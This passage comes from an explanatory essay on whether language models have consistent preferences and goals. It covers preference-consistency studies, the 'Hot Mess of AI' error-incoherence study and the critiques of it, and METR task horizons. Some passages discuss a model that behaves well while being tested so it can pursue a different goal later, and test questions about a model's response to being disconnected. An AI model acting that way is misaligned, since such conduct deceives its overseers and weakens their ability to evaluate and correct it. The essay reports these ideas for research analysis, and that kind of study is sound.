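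Size alone did not reliably predict consistency in the other studies. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, needed fewer rankings for the Moral Machine but more for jokes. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than both the smaller Nano and the standard GPT-5.4. They suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make it more consistent, but they didn't test this.

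Reasoning before answering usually helped more. The table shows the share of seven-step series in which improving an outcome never made it win less often.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

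With reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model was as consistent as the largest, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less consistent, so reasoning doesn't reliably improve consistency. It also helped less with religion and personal freedom, the two subjects on which the models were least consistent, than with saving lives and species. Wasson and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster both tested models without reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

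Training can also change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of *β*, one representing near-indifference to risk and the other more caution, and its later choices closely matched each target. Grace described this route to consistency, in which designers make the changes. However, the model already ranked investments consistently before this training, so the experiment shows that designers can choose a model's utility function but does not show that they can remove its contradictions.

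A user can sometimes get consistent choices without changing the model by asking each question with the options in both orders and acting on the average. The model's answers would still contradict each other, but the contradictions would no longer appear in the user's choices. Those choices would follow a ranking that the model may not give in any single setting, as the averaged moral rankings demonstrate, so the user would have to decide whether that ranking is a good one to follow.

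None of these seven studies observed a model revising its preferences. Reasoning can change an answer before the model gives it, but whereas interviewers had shown the gamblers their contradictory answers and asked what they wanted to change, the researchers didn't do this with models. Buchanan and Foster put each question in a separate session, and Ford and colleagues left earlier answers out of their prompts, so those models couldn't notice a conflict. To test whether models can resolve one, researchers could show a model three of its answers that form a cycle, let it change any of them, and then ask about related options in a new session. If the cycle came back, the model would have corrected its answers in the first session without changing the preferences it expresses in the next.

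## Language models on long tasks

A questionnaire asks a language model for one choice at a time, but a model that repairs a large program may take a hundred actions in a row. If it fails, it may have steadily pursued the wrong goal, or it may not have pursued any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which of these happens. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their own average. Together they make up the whole error:

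mean squared error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two models estimate the length of a table, and both have a mean squared error of 9. The first model's estimates are always 3 centimetres too high, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's estimates are 3 centimetres too high half the time and 3 centimetres too low the other half. Their average is correct, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9, and its error-incoherence is 1.

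The score measures the make-up of the error, not its size. A third model that missed by a tenth of a centimetre in either direction would also score 1, although it would be far more accurate than the other two.

Many tasks have no distance to measure, only success or failure. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so the score for that test is simply *p*. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that passes once in ten scores 0.1. Improvement on a single test therefore raises error-incoherence automatically. Over several tests, the score also depends on how the failures are spread:

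| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Passes overall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Fails either test at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | ½ |

Error-incoherence doesn't measure how inconsistent a model's preferences are. A model with the professor's circular preferences would score 0 if it paid the dean $60 on every attempt, because it would always make the same mistake. A model that wanted only the food in the corridor would still score 0.9 if it misread the map one time in ten. A low score also doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has probably just learned something false.

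### Sixty entities in order

The idea behind the study came from Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote it, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He doubted that intelligence makes agents single-minded, as people assume when they fear that a highly intelligent machine will do enormous harm by relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently, since humans seem to be the cleverest animals yet often work against themselves.

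He tested this by collecting opinions. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five judges then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the judges his hypothesis. He asked about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

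The judges ranked the more intelligent living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models as less coherent. The judges of intelligence largely agreed, but the judges of coherence often disagreed, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had read the question differently. He also pointed out that we may see less coherence in animals whose plans we can't follow, so a crow could look more confused than a sea anemone even if it were just as coherent.

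A commenter later pointed out that the three versions of the question are not equivalent. The first two favour anything with a simple goal, such as a thermostat. The third is about waste, and someone with many complicated goals may waste very little. The survey therefore doesn't show whether more intelligent agents lose more through conflicts among their desires. Even if they do, they could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested multiplying an agent's total ability by the share of it that serves a consistent purpose. By this measure, an agent with ten times another's ability but half the share would achieve five times as much.

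### The same question thirty times

The 2026 study used measurements rather than opinions. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on several kinds of task. These included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question and, for the science and general-knowledge questions, also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

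They scored the software repairs by applying the pass-or-fail formula to each automatic test of the repaired program. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities given to each option, and other versions gave similar results. When they let models answer the safety questions freely, there was no designated correct answer, so they measured only how much the answers varied.

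The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. On the science questions, bias and variance both grew as the reasoning got longer, and variance grew faster. Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but this doesn't guarantee more error-incoherence, because mistakes can be systematic as well as random. On any single pass-or-fail test, failing more often lowers error-incoherence. One commenter called the result obvious on the assumption that mistakes are random.

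Longer reasoning may still be a sign of a harder question rather than a cause of erratic answers. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length and compared the two groups. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. This is possible because two sets of attempts can pass equally often even when their failures are distributed differently, as the table above shows.

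*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that long attempts would vary more whoever made them, because on many questions a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can justify almost any. Another of the study's findings also suggests that length isn't the cause. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons for unusually long at a given setting has got into difficulty.

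Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias and variance are both 4, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 1 and the score from ½ to ⅕. Averaging works for questions, but a model that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't undo that action and average it with other attempts.

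### Larger models and harder questions

If capability made models more coherent in this sense, larger models should make more systematic errors. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and ranked questions by difficulty according to how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on easy and hard questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

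The larger models' scores could rise even if their answers varied less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4 on hard questions, and a larger one has 2 and 2. The larger model has half the variance and a third of the total error, but its score is ½ rather than ⅓ because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the study's summary gave too much weight to cases where error-incoherence rose with model size. For the Gemma 3 family, it fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM thought the upward trends for Qwen3 were noise. One of the study's authors replied that two of the three settings showed a clear link between greater intelligence and more erratic errors. But those two were the 2023 survey, which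 collected opinions, and an experiment with very small networks. The third setting, language models answering questions, gave the mixed result. The authors' revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

In the small-network experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. The surface was a bowl in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned from 20,000 recorded paths to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

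Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM answers that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had learned to aim at something else, so the result provides almost no evidence about capable systems with the wrong goal. The variance here reflects differences between starting points rather than between attempts at one task, because the networks always made the same prediction from the same position.

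The study's general reason for expecting erratic failures on long tasks is that random errors build up unless something corrects them. But uncorrected systematic errors also build up, and eventually they do so faster. If a model makes a random error of 0.1 in either direction at each step and also drifts by 0.01 in one direction, then after *n* steps the variance is 0.01*n* and the squared bias is 0.0001*n*². Error-incoherence is 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. A rise in error-incoherence over the task lengths the researchers tested therefore may not continue on much longer tasks.

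### The dispute over the word

RobertM mainly objected to the word "incoherence", which to most readers suggests an agent that can't pursue its goals effectively. A nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. Another commenter pointed out that good players of many games deliberately randomize their moves, so variation can be part of an excellent strategy.

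One author agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured. The same author listed two other things "coherence" might mean, neither of which they had studied: making few errors, and making errors that resemble one another within a single attempt. Another author apologised for the original blog post, which they had written more hastily than the paper, and revised it. This author also thought the nearly perfect model's high score was good news, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably change from one attempt to the next.

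The authors still defended the paper, including its argument that it is hard to train a language model to be an optimiser. The argument is that, among all possible systems that change over time, those that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare. RobertM replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, but training produces them because developers try to build them, and developers are also trying to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. One author accepted this, but answered that developers are trying to reduce the total error, not to change the proportions of bias and variance in the remaining error.

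They also disagreed about a model that behaves well during tests so that it can pursue a different goal later. The author classed this as bias, since the model consistently brings about a result its designers didn't want. RobertM replied in the comments that the model could look friendly and erratic while anyone was measuring it. Both points can be true. Similarly, measuring the maze-solving network's errors during training would have missed its attraction to the corner.

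### Jobs that take a person twelve hours

Another critic asked how models could be getting less coherent when they keep completing longer tasks. The usual evidence for this progress comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task about eight times, and a fitted curve predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time the humans took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

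This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster after 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The true value for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR's graph showed 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

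A model that completes a twelve-hour job has directed a long series of actions at one result. A utility function that rewards only the finished job will probably predict the model's behaviour well during that attempt. But someone else chose the result and wrote it down. Lee points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas goals at work often change as a project develops. Success on such tasks shows that a model can keep pursuing a goal it was given, but doesn't show that it has a goal of its own that lasts from one job to the next.

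The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If a model went off course at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, so the model must have failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than going off course over time. Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours, which is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon and much closer to what a constant rate would produce.

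Models perform worse still on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses internal company figures to estimate that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

A model with a longer horizon can still make more erratic errors, because it can fail less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is random. The horizon doesn't distinguish between the two models in the earlier table, because they pass equally often. The 2026 study's findings may not apply to the models with the longest horizons, because Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025 and didn't test GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview. METR's repeated attempts could give a first indication of whether these models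 fail the same tasks each time, although Hägele and colleagues needed about 30 attempts per question for stable estimates.

### Getting ahead and knowing what one wants

In a separate argument on LessWrong, the writer doubts that training an AI to be capable will also give it a single purpose, because people pursue the two in different ways. People who want to be able to do more try to earn money, take courses and befriend the powerful, while people who want to bring their desires into harmony go on long walks, reflect on what they have wanted over the years, or try very different ways of living. These activities have little in common and compete for time, and someone could spend a lifetime seeking inner unity and accomplish nothing else. Children and language models both absorb a tangle of habits from others before they can examine them.

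One reply was that coherence only requires an agent to avoid dominated strategies, not to have a single purpose. An ambitious person with a dozen unrelated interests can do that quite well. On this view, the long walks are mostly irrelevant, and people who succeed at difficult things are already fairly coherent while doing them.

Another reply was that long tasks require coherence from any kind of mind, because a process that completes a complicated job over several weeks has to keep its actions directed at that job. Developers are training models to do this. The original writer largely agreed, but distinguished a single run of a model from the trained network behind it. Each run might pursue its task consistently even if the network has no purpose common to all its runs. The person who replied also expected the parts of a mind with long-term goals to gain control of the rest, because parts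 without such goals don't plan ahead. The writer answered that training data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its own plans do, and may favor short-term habits instead.

Observing what models do beyond their instructions could help settle what they want. One writer argued that a model that wanted to complete tasks, the way an ambitious person wants to succeed, would try to get more of them. The writer said that current models don't, and that they carry out the instruction in front of them and show little interest in anything else. A researcher who had run experiments on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed. Neither confusion nor a wish to follow instructions could explain everything the models did in those experiments, and the researcher concluded that they also had preferences about what would happen after the current task.
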